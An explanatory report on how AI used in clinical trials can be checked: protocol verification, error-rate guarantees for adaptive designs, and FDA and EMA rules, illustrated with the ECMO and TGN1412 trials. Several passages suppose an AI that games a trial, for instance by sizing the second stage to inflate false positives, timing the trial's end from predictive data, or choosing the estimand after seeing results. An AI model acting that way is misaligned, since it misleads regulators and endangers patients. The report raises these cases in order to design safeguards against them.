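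The trial also updated the urn using only one endpoint, death or recovery of the lungs. Three of the 11 survivors died later, including one who had a brain haemorrhage during ECMO and died at 18 months. At least four others had developmental delay or mild neurological problems. The later British trial instead measured survival to one year without severe disability.

The trial's consent procedure also caused dispute. The team sought consent only after randomisation, and only from parents whose baby had been assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues argued that this spared distraught families a confusing choice. But the parents of the baby who died on the usual treatment therefore had no say in whether their child joined the trial. Software could have confirmed that the team followed the protocol, but not that the protocol treated those parents fairly.

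### TGN1412, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes its first human trial, in which eight healthy men took part in London on 13 March 2006. Six received the drug and two a placebo, ten minutes apart. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after a dose. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill with a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemicals that drive inflammation. Their lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived after intensive care.

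The dose had looked very cautious because it was 500 times lower than a dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses. Such a margin helps if people react like monkeys but are more sensitive. It gave no protection here because the human reaction was of a different kind. Certain human immune cells carry the drug's target in a way that the monkeys' cells do not. An expert group later calculated that the first dose would have occupied about 90% of the targets in the body. Companies now often start drugs of this type at doses that occupy 10% or less.

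The same review also describes a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine in which five people died and two needed liver transplants, although studies in several animal species had shown no sign of the danger.

The danger from TGN1412 had been foreseen. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes an assessment, written on the sponsor's notepaper, that the risk of a cytokine storm was "low" but could not be excluded. Nobody had quantified the "low" risk. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the short intervals between volunteers, and the ethics committee did not question a plan to dose all eight within two hours. A guarantee required to hold for every foreseen effect would have had to cover the storm, however unlikely it seemed.

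The team could have had such a guarantee without knowing what the drug would do. If serious reactions appear within 24 hours, and the team waits that long after the first dose before giving anyone else the drug, at most one person is harmed before the trial can stop. Britain's expert group recommended giving the first dose to one person only, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The delay would have made almost no difference to future patients. The guarantee depends on reactions appearing within 24 hours, so it would not cover harm that takes weeks to develop.

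The absence of serious reactions in the first group would not have shown that the drug was safe either. When six people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, we can be 95% confident only that the risk of one is below 39%. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that protocols define "safety" in terms that people can apply, estimate risks in numbers, and justify the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. It also called for a public debate about how much risk healthy volunteers may take.

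### What software can check in a protocol

Software can check only protocols written in a form it can read. Two standards now help. ICH, an international body of medicines regulators and drug companies, approved a common protocol template called M11 in November 2025. CDISC, a data-standards organisation, developed the Unified Study Definitions Model (USDM). DIA Global Forum's *From Documents to Digital Data* explains that USDM represents a trial's design, visit schedule, workflow and eligibility rules as linked data.

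The simplest checks concern single fields. The European Medicines Agency's M11 technical specification, *ICH M11 Clinical electronic structured harmonised protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025), took effect in Europe in June 2026. It sets out which fields are required, what values they may take and how they depend on one another. For example, an original protocol can't have an amendment number, and an amendment that doesn't apply everywhere must name the countries, regions or sites it covers.

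With eligibility rules in logical form, a solver can look for contradictions that are easy to miss. Suppose three rules sit on different pages of a protocol:

- Participants must have a kidney function score below 45.
- Participants must be taking drug M.
- Nobody may join who takes drug M and has a score below 50.

Any two of these rules are compatible, but together they exclude everyone. A solver can prove this without looking at a single patient.

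Visit schedules also suit formal checking. Suppose a liver test must be no more than three days old when a participant takes each dose. The schedule puts the test two days before the dose, but lets the clinic do the test a day early and give the dose two days late. The test could then be five days old, and a verifier would find that case. Software can also compare the protocol with the systems that carry it out. pharmaphorum's *Agentic AI and the human element*, by an engineer at Lindus Health, gives the example of a protocol that requires daily patient reports while the reminder system is set to weekly.

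Software can also check some safety rules once somebody has written them down. For example, it could require the gap between dosing one volunteer and the next to be longer than the time a reaction takes to appear plus the time the laboratory needs for its tests. The ten-minute gap in the TGN1412 trial would have failed this check, because the protocol had blood tests analysed eight hours after the dose, at a laboratory elsewhere.

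These tools are still being developed. CDISC has written conformance rules for USDM and is working on versions that computers can run directly, according to its *Welcome to Digital Data Flow (DDF) for Clinical Trial Protocols*. Clinical Leader (2026) reported that most members of TransCelerate, an industry group that works with CDISC on USDM, had digital protocol projects under way by January 2026.

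A protocol can pass all these checks and still describe a bad trial. The FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026) states that the template does not teach people how to design a good trial. Many M11 fields hold free text, and software can confirm that a reason for the starting dose has been entered but can't tell whether it is sound. People still have to judge whether the endpoint matters to patients, whether the eligibility rules are fair and whether volunteers can understand the consent form. For TGN1412, a formal check could have caught the ten-minute gap, but it would have taken better experiments on human cells to show that the dose was far too high.

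## Error-rate guarantees for trials that adapt

Software can't tell whether a protocol describes a good trial, but statisticians can limit how often a useless drug is declared effective. Some of these limits provably hold even if an opaque AI redesigns the trial halfway through.

The proofs use z-scores and p-values. A z-score is the observed difference between two treatments divided by its standard error. If the drug has no effect, the z-score exceeds 1.96 by chance in 2.5% of trials. The p-value is the probability of a z-score at least as high as the observed one if the drug has no effect, so a z-score of 1.96 has a p-value of 0.025.

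### Looking more than once

Researchers who test their results once at the 5% level, counting differences in either direction, have a 5% chance of a false finding. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to 14%, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. It is 19% with ten tests and 37% with a hundred. An AI that tested the data every night at the same threshold would find a significant effect for any drug, even one that did nothing, if the trial went on long enough.

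Group-sequential designs solve this problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three classic rules for five looks. Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. Peto's requires 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts very strict and relaxes to about 0.04 at the last look. Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but a final p-value of 0.03 fails under it and succeeds under the other two.

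These rules originally required researchers to fix the number and spacing of the looks. Alpha spending removes this restriction. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* describes how statisticians split alpha, the total permitted error rate, into one part for each look. Under a simple proportional rule with an alpha of 2.5%, a committee that first meets when 30% of the data are in can spend 0.75%, so the drug needs a p-value of 0.0075 or less. If the committee next meets at 70%, it can spend another 1%. The committee can choose its meeting dates freely, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the results. It also can't use promising results as a reason to enlarge the trial.

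### Redesigning a trial between stages

A combination test allows much bigger changes. Researchers run the trial in two stages with different participants and calculate a separate z-score for each, z₁ and z₂. Before the trial starts, they fix two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose squares add up to 1. The final z-score is

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

If the drug has no effect, z₁ follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. z₂ does too, whatever happened in the first stage, because it is calculated from new participants. The variance of the weighted sum is w₁² + w₂² = 1, so z follows the same curve and exceeds 1.96 2.5% of the time.

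Statisticians call this the inverse-normal method because they convert each stage's p-value to a z-score. With equal weights, z-scores of 1.2 and 1.9 combine to (1.2 + 1.9) ÷ √2 = 2.19. That is above 1.96, so the trial succeeds, although neither stage would have succeeded alone.

The formula doesn't include the number of participants. After seeing the first stage's results, an AI could double the size of the second stage, choose different hospitals or switch to a more sensitive statistical test, and z₂ would still follow the same curve if the drug were useless.

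A short proof by Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, covers every design of this kind. The first-stage result determines an error allowance for the second stage, which is the highest permitted chance that a useless drug will still pass. With equal weights, the allowances are:

| First-stage z-score | Second-stage z-score needed | Error allowance |
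|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 3.8% |
| 1.2 | 1.57 | 5.8% |
| 1.9 | 0.87 | 19% |
| 2.5 | 0.27 | 39% |

If the drug is useless, the allowance averages 2.5% over all possible first-stage results. The trial's overall error rate is the average of its second-stage error rates, so it can't exceed 2.5% if the second stage always stays within its allowance. Nobody has to specify what the AI would have done after a different first-stage result, or understand why it chose this design. As with an exact filter on a grid controller, the proof doesn't depend on the AI's weights. The AI can also add more stages by treating the allowance as the alpha of a new combination test.

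The guarantee has four conditions:

- Researchers fix the first stage, the weights and the threshold before the trial.
- They fix the second stage's design and statistical test before seeing any of its results.
- The second-stage p-value is valid given everything the AI saw earlier. For a useless drug, it falls below 1% at most 1% of the time, below 5% at most 5% of the time, and so on.
- The question stays the same, or the analysis corrects for the AI's choice among several questions.

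The third condition can fail when the outcome is survival, because researchers are still following the first-stage participants when the AI redesigns the trial. If the AI sees tumour scans that predict which of them will die soon, it could time the end of the trial to make the drug look good. *Adaptive Survival Trials* (2014) calculates that the error rate could reach 15% instead of 2.5% in one setting, and go higher if the redesign came earlier. This worst case unrealistically assumes perfect predictions, but an AI might come closer to it than a committee would. The protocol should either withhold such data from the AI or fix in advance how long researchers will follow the first group.

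The fourth condition matters when an AI picks whichever of two doses looks better, because that dose probably looks better partly by luck. Closed testing corrects for this. Researchers declare dose A effective only if they can reject both "dose A has no effect" and "neither dose has any effect".

Combination tests are more than 30 years old, but *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports that clinical researchers have been slow to adopt adaptive methods, largely because many are unfamiliar with them.

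### What the flexibility costs

Fixed weights use the data less efficiently when the stages end up very different in size. If the second stage grows to four times the size of the first and the weights stay equal, each first-stage participant counts twice as much as each later one. The trial is then as informative as an efficiently weighted one with 10% fewer participants. If the second stage is twice the size of the first, the loss is 3%. *Enhancing single-arm phase II trials by inclusion of matched control patients* (2020) likewise describes the loss of power as limited unless the change in size is extreme.

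If the AI must be free to stop or extend the trial at any moment, researchers can use the betting method described earlier for run-time monitors. They start with an imaginary £1, bet against the claim that the drug has no effect, and declare the drug effective if the £1 grows to £40. If the drug has no effect, this happens in at most 2.5% of trials. Statisticians call the running total an e-value.

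Brannath and Fischer prove that e-values and combination tests are formally equivalent. In the example above, a first-stage z-score of 1.2 turns the £1 into £2.32, which is the 5.8% allowance divided by 2.5%. In the second stage, the researchers stake all of it on a single bet that ends with £40 or nothing. This uses the full 2.5%, but leaves no money to continue with if the trial narrowly fails. Researchers who bet more cautiously can recruit more people later, but are less likely to succeed in the trial they planned.

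In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) measured this loss of power in a simulated trial with 20 looks at the data. A group-sequential rule detected a working drug 86.1% of the time, the e-value rule 72.3%, and a Bayesian rule tuned to the same error rate 68.8%. Rules that did not correct for the repeated looks had error rates of 13 to 15%, against a target of 2.5%. The e-value rule did better than the group-sequential rule only under continuous monitoring. An AI that redesigns a trial once or twice should therefore use a combination test.

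### When researchers simply pool the data

An AI that changes the size of a trial can raise the false-positive rate of an ordinary analysis, which pools all participants as if nothing had changed. Suppose the first 100 participants give a z-score of 1.9 and the plan is to recruit 100 more. If the drug is useless, the pooled z-score has a 19% chance of ending above 1.96. Cutting the second stage to six people raises this to nearly a third, because six results can't lower the score much and slightly favorable ones are enough to lift it above 1.96. An equally weighted combination test keeps the chance at 19% whatever the size of the second stage.

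In 1995, the statisticians Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger showed that choosing a trial's second-stage size to make a false positive as likely as possible raises the error rate from 2.5% to 6.2%. Few people would do this on purpose, but an AI rewarded for successful trials could learn to.

Some changes are safe even with pooled data. Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate*, cites a proof that increasing the sample size doesn't raise the error rate if the interim results give the trial a better than even chance of success. The guarantee depends on the AI following this rule, so someone would have to enforce it.

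Hiding who got which treatment doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) examines trials in which the person choosing the sample size sees the results but not the treatments. If the drug strongly affects a second measurement, such as a blood marker, that measurement can reveal who got the drug. In the extreme case, where the second measurement is perfectly correlated with the main outcome, the error rate again reaches 6.2%. An AI that is good at finding patterns in blinded data therefore needs a combination test as much as an AI that sees the treatment labels does.

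### Changing each treatment's share

Limits on error rates are harder to prove when an algorithm changes the share of participants on each treatment as results arrive. Researchers have usually relied on simulations, or on theory for very large trials, but *Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* (2018) points out that neither guarantees the error rate, particularly in small trials. For a large class of allocation rules, it proves a limit on the chance that, in a trial of several treatments, at least one ineffective treatment is declared better than the control.

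*A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) uses a computer to search for the allocation rule with the most power among those that keep the error rate within a limit. It treats the trial as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning in which each action affects what may happen next. Here, each action assigns the next participant to a treatment. The final decision is based on an exact test, which uses the probabilities of the trial's possible results instead of a bell-curve approximation. Those probabilities depend on the allocation rule, so the guarantee no longer holds if an AI departs from the rule during the trial.

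### Using AI predictions in the analysis

AI can also make the final analysis more precise without deciding anything about how the trial runs. In prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), a model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would do without the new drug. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, developed the method at the company Unlearn.AI. In its simplest form, the estimate is

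effect = (difference in average outcomes) − b × (difference in average predictions)

Each difference is the drug group's average minus the control group's. A regression sets b according to how well the predictions match the outcomes.

Suppose symptoms worsen by 5 points on the drug and 8 on the placebo, a difference of −3. The model had predicted 6 and 7, because slightly healthier people happened to get the drug. If b is 1, the adjusted effect is −3 − (−1) = −2, so the drug prevented 2 points of decline instead of 3.

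Bad predictions can't systematically bias the result towards either group, because the coin toss that assigns treatments doesn't depend on them. The expected difference between the groups' average predictions is therefore zero, however wrong the predictions are. If the model predicts 10 points too many for everyone, the difference doesn't change. If the predictions are noise, the regression sets b close to zero and the estimate is about as precise as without them. Good predictions reduce the variance roughly in proportion to the square of their correlation with the outcome. A correlation of 0.5 gives the same precision with about 25% fewer participants, and Schuler and colleagues consider reductions of 10 to 30% realistic.

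The proof has these conditions:

- Researchers assign treatments at random, and one participant's outcome doesn't affect another's.
- The model is ready before the analysis and uses only data from before treatment.
- Nobody in the trial also appears in the training data.
- The outcome is a continuous measure, such as a symptom score, and the effect is a difference in averages.
- Statisticians calculate the standard error with a "robust" formula, which remains valid if the regression describes the outcomes badly.
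- The trial is large, because the guarantee is an approximation that improves with size.

The past patients don't have to resemble the participants, though the predictions will probably be less useful if they don't. Seya and Taguri (2026), in *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment*, also prove that in large samples, errors from training the model on limited data add nothing to the uncertainty about the drug's effect. They recommend a more conservative formula for researchers who have few past patients and want to be cautious.

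The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to trials that measure the time until an event such as death. Analysts of these trials often use a Cox model, which compares how quickly events occur in each group. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) warns that adding the prediction to this model breaks the guarantee, because the ratio of event rates among similar patients can differ from the ratio in the whole group even when randomisation works perfectly. The paper proposes a different adjustment that restores the guarantee.

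Replacing real control patients with predicted ones is much riskier. If half the control group's outcomes came from a model that was 2 points too pessimistic, a useless drug would appear to help by 1 point. A larger trial would make this false effect look more certain.

### Proof by simulation

Some adaptive designs are too complicated for researchers to prove a limit on the error rate mathematically. Researchers can instead simulate the trial thousands of times for a particular set of success rates and count the false findings. But nobody knows the true success rates, and the error rate may be higher at values between the ones simulated.

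Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, fill these gaps with what they call the Tilt-Bound. Two nearby sets of success rates produce similar data, so a rule that sees only the data can't behave very differently under them. For a single normally distributed z-score, let a be the error rate at a simulated point and v the distance to another point in standard errors. For small v, the best version of the bound on the error rate at the second point simplifies to

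exp(−(√ln(1/a) − v/√2)²)

In one example, the error rate is 1.36% at the simulated point. A quarter of a standard error away, the bound on the error rate is 2.73% and the true rate is 2.5%. The bound doesn't depend on how the trial makes its decisions, so it works for any algorithm that researchers can simulate.

Yang and colleagues first applied it to a trial of one treatment in four groups of 35 patients. The trial's statistical model shares information between groups, so strong results in one make the treatment look better in the others. Its designers had set it to make few errors when the treatment worked in no group, but for some other combinations of success rates, the bound on the error rate was as high as 60%.

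They then adjusted a more complex design to keep the error rate at 2.5%. The design compares three treatments with a control in up to 800 people, and may drop treatments or stop early. The proof covers every combination of success rates between about 27% and 73%. They divided this range into 38.6 million small regions and ran between 2,048 and 524,288 simulations in each, using the most where errors were most likely. The 960 billion simulations took five days on one graphics processor. Using the finest grid everywhere would have required about 160 million times as many simulations.

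In the worst case, which designers might not think to test, the control and two treatments succeed about 62% of the time and the third treatment only 27%. At success rates below 27%, which the proof doesn't cover, the error rate rises to about 3.1%. The proof also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent and that success rates stay constant. Strictly, the 2.5% limit is an average over the random simulations that set the design's final threshold.

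Yang and colleagues speculate that the method could check a neural network that assigns treatments or decides when to stop. A small, fixed network might be fast enough. A language model that took one second per simulated trial would need about 30,000 years to simulate 960 billion trials, and would have to repeat them all after retraining. The computation also grows quickly with the number of unknown success rates, and the paper's examples have at most four. A combination test is far more practical for a large or changing AI because it doesn't require simulating the AI.

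### What a low error rate leaves out

All these guarantees depend on unbiased measurements. Suppose the doctors who rate symptoms can guess who got the drug and rate those people more generously. If this bias adds 1 to the final z-score, the error rate rises from 2.5% to 17%. With four times as many people, the standard error halves, so the same bias adds 2 and the error rate rises to 52%.

Changes during recruitment can also bias the results of an adaptive trial. Suppose a useless drug and a placebo each go to 50 people, and half of each group recovers. Care then improves, so that 70% of later patients recover whichever they take, but an algorithm gives the drug to 80 of the next 100 patients and the placebo to the other 20. Overall, 62% recover on the drug and 56% on the placebo. A combination test would compare the groups within each stage and find no difference. If the algorithm instead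 changes the allocation after every participant, there are no such stages, so the analysis has to correct for time in another way. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that adaptive allocation can perform poorly in long trials if the treatment's effect itself changes.

Leaks of interim results are another danger. *Benefits, challenges and obstacles of adaptive clinical trial designs* (Chow and Corey, 2011) warns that flexibility increases the risk of operational bias, which comes from how people run the trial. If people know that the AI enlarges a trial only after moderately good results, announcing a larger trial reveals that the interim results were moderately good. Doctors may then enrol different patients or judge outcomes differently, and the second-stage p-value may no longer be valid.

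A low error rate also doesn't protect participants. An AI could keep the rate at 2.5% while giving hundreds of people a dangerous dose. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits* describes learning algorithms for early trials that weigh both safety and benefit, but weighing them doesn't set a limit on harm.

Some dose-finding designs use a rule called overdose control, under which the team raises the dose only if the chance that the next dose is too high, estimated from a statistical model, is below a fixed limit, often 25%. Suppose the model allows for two kinds of drug. A mild drug causes bad reactions in 10% of people at the current dose and 20% at the next, while a harsh one causes them in 30% and 50%. The team accepts reactions in up to a third of people, so the next dose is too high only if the drug is harsh.

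If the team initially considers a mild drug and a harsh drug equally likely, three participants without a reaction reduce the chance of a harsh drug to 32%, and the dose must stay where it is. Six reduce it to 18%, and the dose may rise. If the team had started with a 75% chance of a harsh drug, the same six results would leave it at 40%, too high to raise the dose. The protection the limit gives therefore depends on the team's initial beliefs as well as the data, and on the model including the right kind of drug. A drug that does nothing at one dose and causes a cytokine storm at the next, as TGN1412 might have done at a lower starting dose, is neither mild nor harsh in this model. With such a drug, six participants without a reaction would lead the team to raise the dose to the dangerous level.

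## What medicines regulators ask of AI used in trials

Medicines regulators have long accepted mathematical proof that a trial's error rate stays within a limit. For almost everything else an AI might do in a trial, they ask for test results, documents and a person who takes responsibility.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. It drew on them for a draft guidance document, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft describes seven steps by which a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, can show that an AI model is credible:

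1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is good enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the AI compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do and how likely that harm is. The higher the ratings, the stricter the tests and the more information the FDA wants.

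In the FDA's main example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept everyone in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. A sponsor now wants to use an AI to identify low-risk participants who can be sent home. Nothing else informs the choice, so model influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could die, so decision consequence is also high. Together, these make the model risk high. In a second example, an AI checks how full each vial of Drug B is. A wrong volume would be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, which lowers the AI's influence and reduces the model risk to medium.

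For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for the architecture, the training data, proof that the test data were kept separate from the training data, and performance figures with confidence intervals, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A tests its model on past participants, and none of the 300 people the model rates as low-risk had the reaction. By the rule of three, the sponsor can be 95% confident that the risk in this group is below 1%. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 such people, more than most trials enrol.

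The guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not finalised it (Drug Discovery News lists it as pending). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have all left. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. The drug centre plans separate guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

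### Two systems under the framework

The table applies the first three steps to an AI that proposes dose changes and to one that only drafts eligibility criteria. The ratings are a matter of judgment, and the FDA urges sponsors to discuss theirs early.

| | Proposes dose changes | Drafts eligibility criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What dose should this participant take next? | Who can safely join the trial? |
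| Context of use | Reads blood tests and symptoms; a doctor accepts or rejects each proposal | Writes a first draft from old protocols; the trial team checks and rewrites it |
| Model influence | High, unless the doctor has independent evidence | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High, if the drug could harm people who should have been excluded |
| Model risk | High, or medium with a real independent check | Medium, or outside the guidance altogether |

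A doctor who sees only the AI's proposal adds little evidence of their own, so their signature does not automatically lower the first system's influence. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to test the person and the AI as a team. Suppose 2% of the AI's proposals are unsafe. If doctors catch 90% of these, 0.2% of all proposals lead to an unsafe dose. If months of good advice have made the doctors less careful and they catch only half, the figure rises to 1%.

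A sponsor could also add an exact filter that blocks any dose above the protocol's maximum, or any second increase within a week. The FDA's draft accepts "any evidence that could support" a model's credibility, so a proof that the filter works should count. But the draft doesn't give a proof more weight than a test, and a proof about the software can't show that the protocol's maximum is safe.

The second system may fall outside the framework. The draft excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, for instance by helping to write a regulatory submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of results. This exclusion would cover tidying the wording of criteria that doctors have chosen. But if the AI proposes a kidney-function cut-off and nobody recalculates it, the AI has helped decide who takes a risky drug, and the exclusion probably no longer applies.

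### When a model has to stop learning

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has the clearest rule on models that learn during a trial. In its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), the agency does not accept incremental learning in pivotal trials, the late-stage trials regulators rely on most when deciding whether to approve a drug. A sponsor that wants to change a model during such a trial must return to the regulator and amend the statistical analysis plan.

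The sponsor must freeze all parameters of every model used in the analysis before locking the database and revealing who got which treatment. If anyone makes an unplanned change after that, EMA treats the results as exploratory and won't accept them as confirmation that the drug works.

Before a pivotal trial, the sponsor also has to use newly collected data to test any model that affects the main result. If the model fails and the developers revise it, they need a fresh test set, because each retest on the same data is another chance to pass by luck, as with repeated looks at a trial's results. Suppose ten versions of a model are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. On the same 100 test cases, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, purely by luck.

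EMA's ban appears in a passage about data analysis, and it is unclear how far it applies to an algorithm that assigns treatments. Statisticians can write the formulas used in trials such as REMAP-CAP into the plan beforehand, but a neural network that retrains itself between stages is harder to describe in advance. A combination test would still keep the error rate at 2.5%, so EMA's position is stricter than error control requires. There is a case for that strictness in dosing and treatment assignment, because a proof about the error rate does not protect participants, and EMA classes these uses as potentially high-risk for patients even in early trials.

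The EMA is less strict about software that sorts side-effect reports for drugs already on sale. Such a model may keep learning, provided the company validates and monitors it.

The FDA's draft contains no such ban. The agency usually assesses data and model outputs fixed at one point in time, but it recognises that some models adapt automatically, and it wants sponsors to monitor them and repeat the tests when a change affects performance. Its detailed advice on this concerns drug manufacturing, so a sponsor whose dosing model learns during a trial would have to negotiate with the agency. The FDA has gone further for medical devices. Its final guidance of August 2025 lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to an AI model along with the device (Yoo, 2025).

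In January 2026, the two agencies published ten joint principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). These call for scheduled monitoring, periodic re-evaluation and tests of the complete system, including the people who use it. They don't specify when to freeze a model, and they aren't legally binding, as Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* points out. EMA (2026) has yet to draft more specific guidance on AI in clinical development and expects to publish a concept paper first.

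The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has concentrated on AI in medical devices. RAPS likens the joint principles to the good machine-learning practices that the UK adopted with the United States and Canada. Those principles do not set a point at which models in drug trials must be frozen. But British trial law requires approval for substantial changes to a trial, so a sponsor would probably need permission for a model update that changed how participants are dosed.

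### The statistical specification

Regulators are much more exact about statistics. Three guidelines from ICH, the international body behind the M11 protocol template, and one from the FDA cover most of what a verifier would need.

| Document | What it covers | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E9(R1) | Which treatment effect the trial estimates | Final, November 2019 |
| ICH E6(R3), good clinical practice | Who answers for participants, data and computer systems | Final, January 2025 |
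| ICH E20 | How a trial may change while it runs | Draft for consultation, June 2025 |
| FDA guidance on Bayesian methods | How to choose starting assumptions and a threshold for success | Draft, January 2026 |

E9(R1) requires the sponsor to define the "estimand", the effect the trial is meant to measure, including how to handle events such as a participant taking a rescue medicine. Suppose 60 of 100 people recover on a drug, 10 of them after taking the rescue medicine, and 50 of 100 recover on the placebo, 25 of them after taking it. The drug's benefit is 10 percentage points if every recovery counts, but 25 points if needing the rescue medicine counts as failure. Both definitions are reasonable, but an AI that could choose between them after seeing the data would pick the one that showed the larger benefit.

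The E20 draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned" changes based on interim results. The proofs also allow unplanned changes, so an AI that invents a new second stage halfway through could stay within its error allowance and still fall outside the definition. Regulators also want assurance that the trial still answers its original question and that nobody leaked the interim results, which controlling the error rate does not provide.

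Under E6(R3), a qualified doctor is responsible for participants' medical care, and sponsors should validate computer systems in proportion to their importance. A trial using a closed-loop dosing system would therefore still need a doctor responsible for each participant's medical care.

The Bayesian draft loosens the link between approval and the Type I error rate. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes what people believe about the drug before the trial, and updates it with the results. Suppose an earlier trial of the same size gave a z-score of 1.5, and the prior counts that trial in full. The new trial then needs a z-score of only 1.27 to bring the combined score to 1.96, and a useless drug would reach that about 10% of the time, four times the usual limit. Supporters argue that the earlier trial is real evidence and that ignoring it exposes more people to experiments.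 Under the draft, sponsors can set the success threshold to keep the usual error rate, or agree with the FDA on another justification. If an AI's predictions supplied the prior, the strength of the guarantee would depend on those predictions.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An allocation algorithm that a sponsor builds for its own trials fits this description well. A commercial language model used to draft eligibility criteria does not, because its developer sells it for many purposes. However, drafting a protocol isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A separate exemption covers testing AI before it goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions.

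EMA notes that software that guides the treatment of individual patients may be a medical device, although other authorities decide whether it is. The AI Act treats a device as high-risk if its AI needs approval from an outside assessment body, as software that informs treatment decisions usually does. Because the Act exempts AI made only for research, a dosing tool made only for that purpose could fall outside the Act and still have to follow the device rules. If the company later sold the tool to hospitals, the tool would lose the exemption, and the Act's high-risk duties would apply from August 2028. Even an approved device may have to meet extra requirements before a trial can use it.

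In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), lawyers at Simmons & Simmons expect most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou describe the EMA's reflection paper as a response to this gap in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI*. For trials, the medicines regulators' own expectations will usually matter more than the Act.

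### Proof for one number, judgment for the rest

Regulators can accept a proof that a trial limits its Type I error rate because the sponsor controls what the proof depends on. The sponsor randomly assigns who gets the drug, so the limit can hold whatever the drug does in the body. Regulators and sponsors also know the maximum error rate allowed.

A test on past patients doesn't offer that protection. The 1% bound for Drug A applies only if future participants resemble the 300 in the test, and the Harvard ECMO trial showed how misleading old records can be. Regulators also haven't set a general limit on the probability that an AI harms a participant, so a sponsor who proved a bound would still have to persuade them that it was low enough.

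They partly make up for this with human review. EMA has qualified an AI tool, AIM-NASH, for trials in a liver disease, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA’s AI Principles Intended To Be ‘Flexible & Long Lasting’*. The tool helps score biopsies under a pathologist's supervision. This is a better check than most because a pathologist can look at the same biopsy and disagree.

Reviewers find it harder to notice what an AI has left out. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write its specifications and procedures. When inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its processes, staff allegedly said the AI had never flagged the requirement. The FDA held the company responsible, but that doesn't make the next reviewer more likely to spot such an omission. Only tests of the human-AI team, with errors planted for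 people to find, would measure how likely that is.

The FDA is still looking for better measures of AI reliability. For its proposed pilot in early-phase trials, it asked what evidence would show that an AI is reliable across different hospitals and patient groups, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s AI In Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI*. Its device centre is considering a different approach to generative AI, which can produce too many outputs to test exhaustively. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the centre may assess such software somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, and accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Relying on monitoring in an early drug trial may detect problems too late to protect the first people dosed.

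Another US agency, the health research agency ARPA-H, wants to extend what statisticians can prove about trials. In September 2026, it launched SURPASS, a programme to build trials that adapt continuously. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) lists "always-valid" analysis among the programme's goals, meaning that results remain statistically sound whenever somebody looks at them. The e-values described earlier have this property, but using them reduces statistical power.
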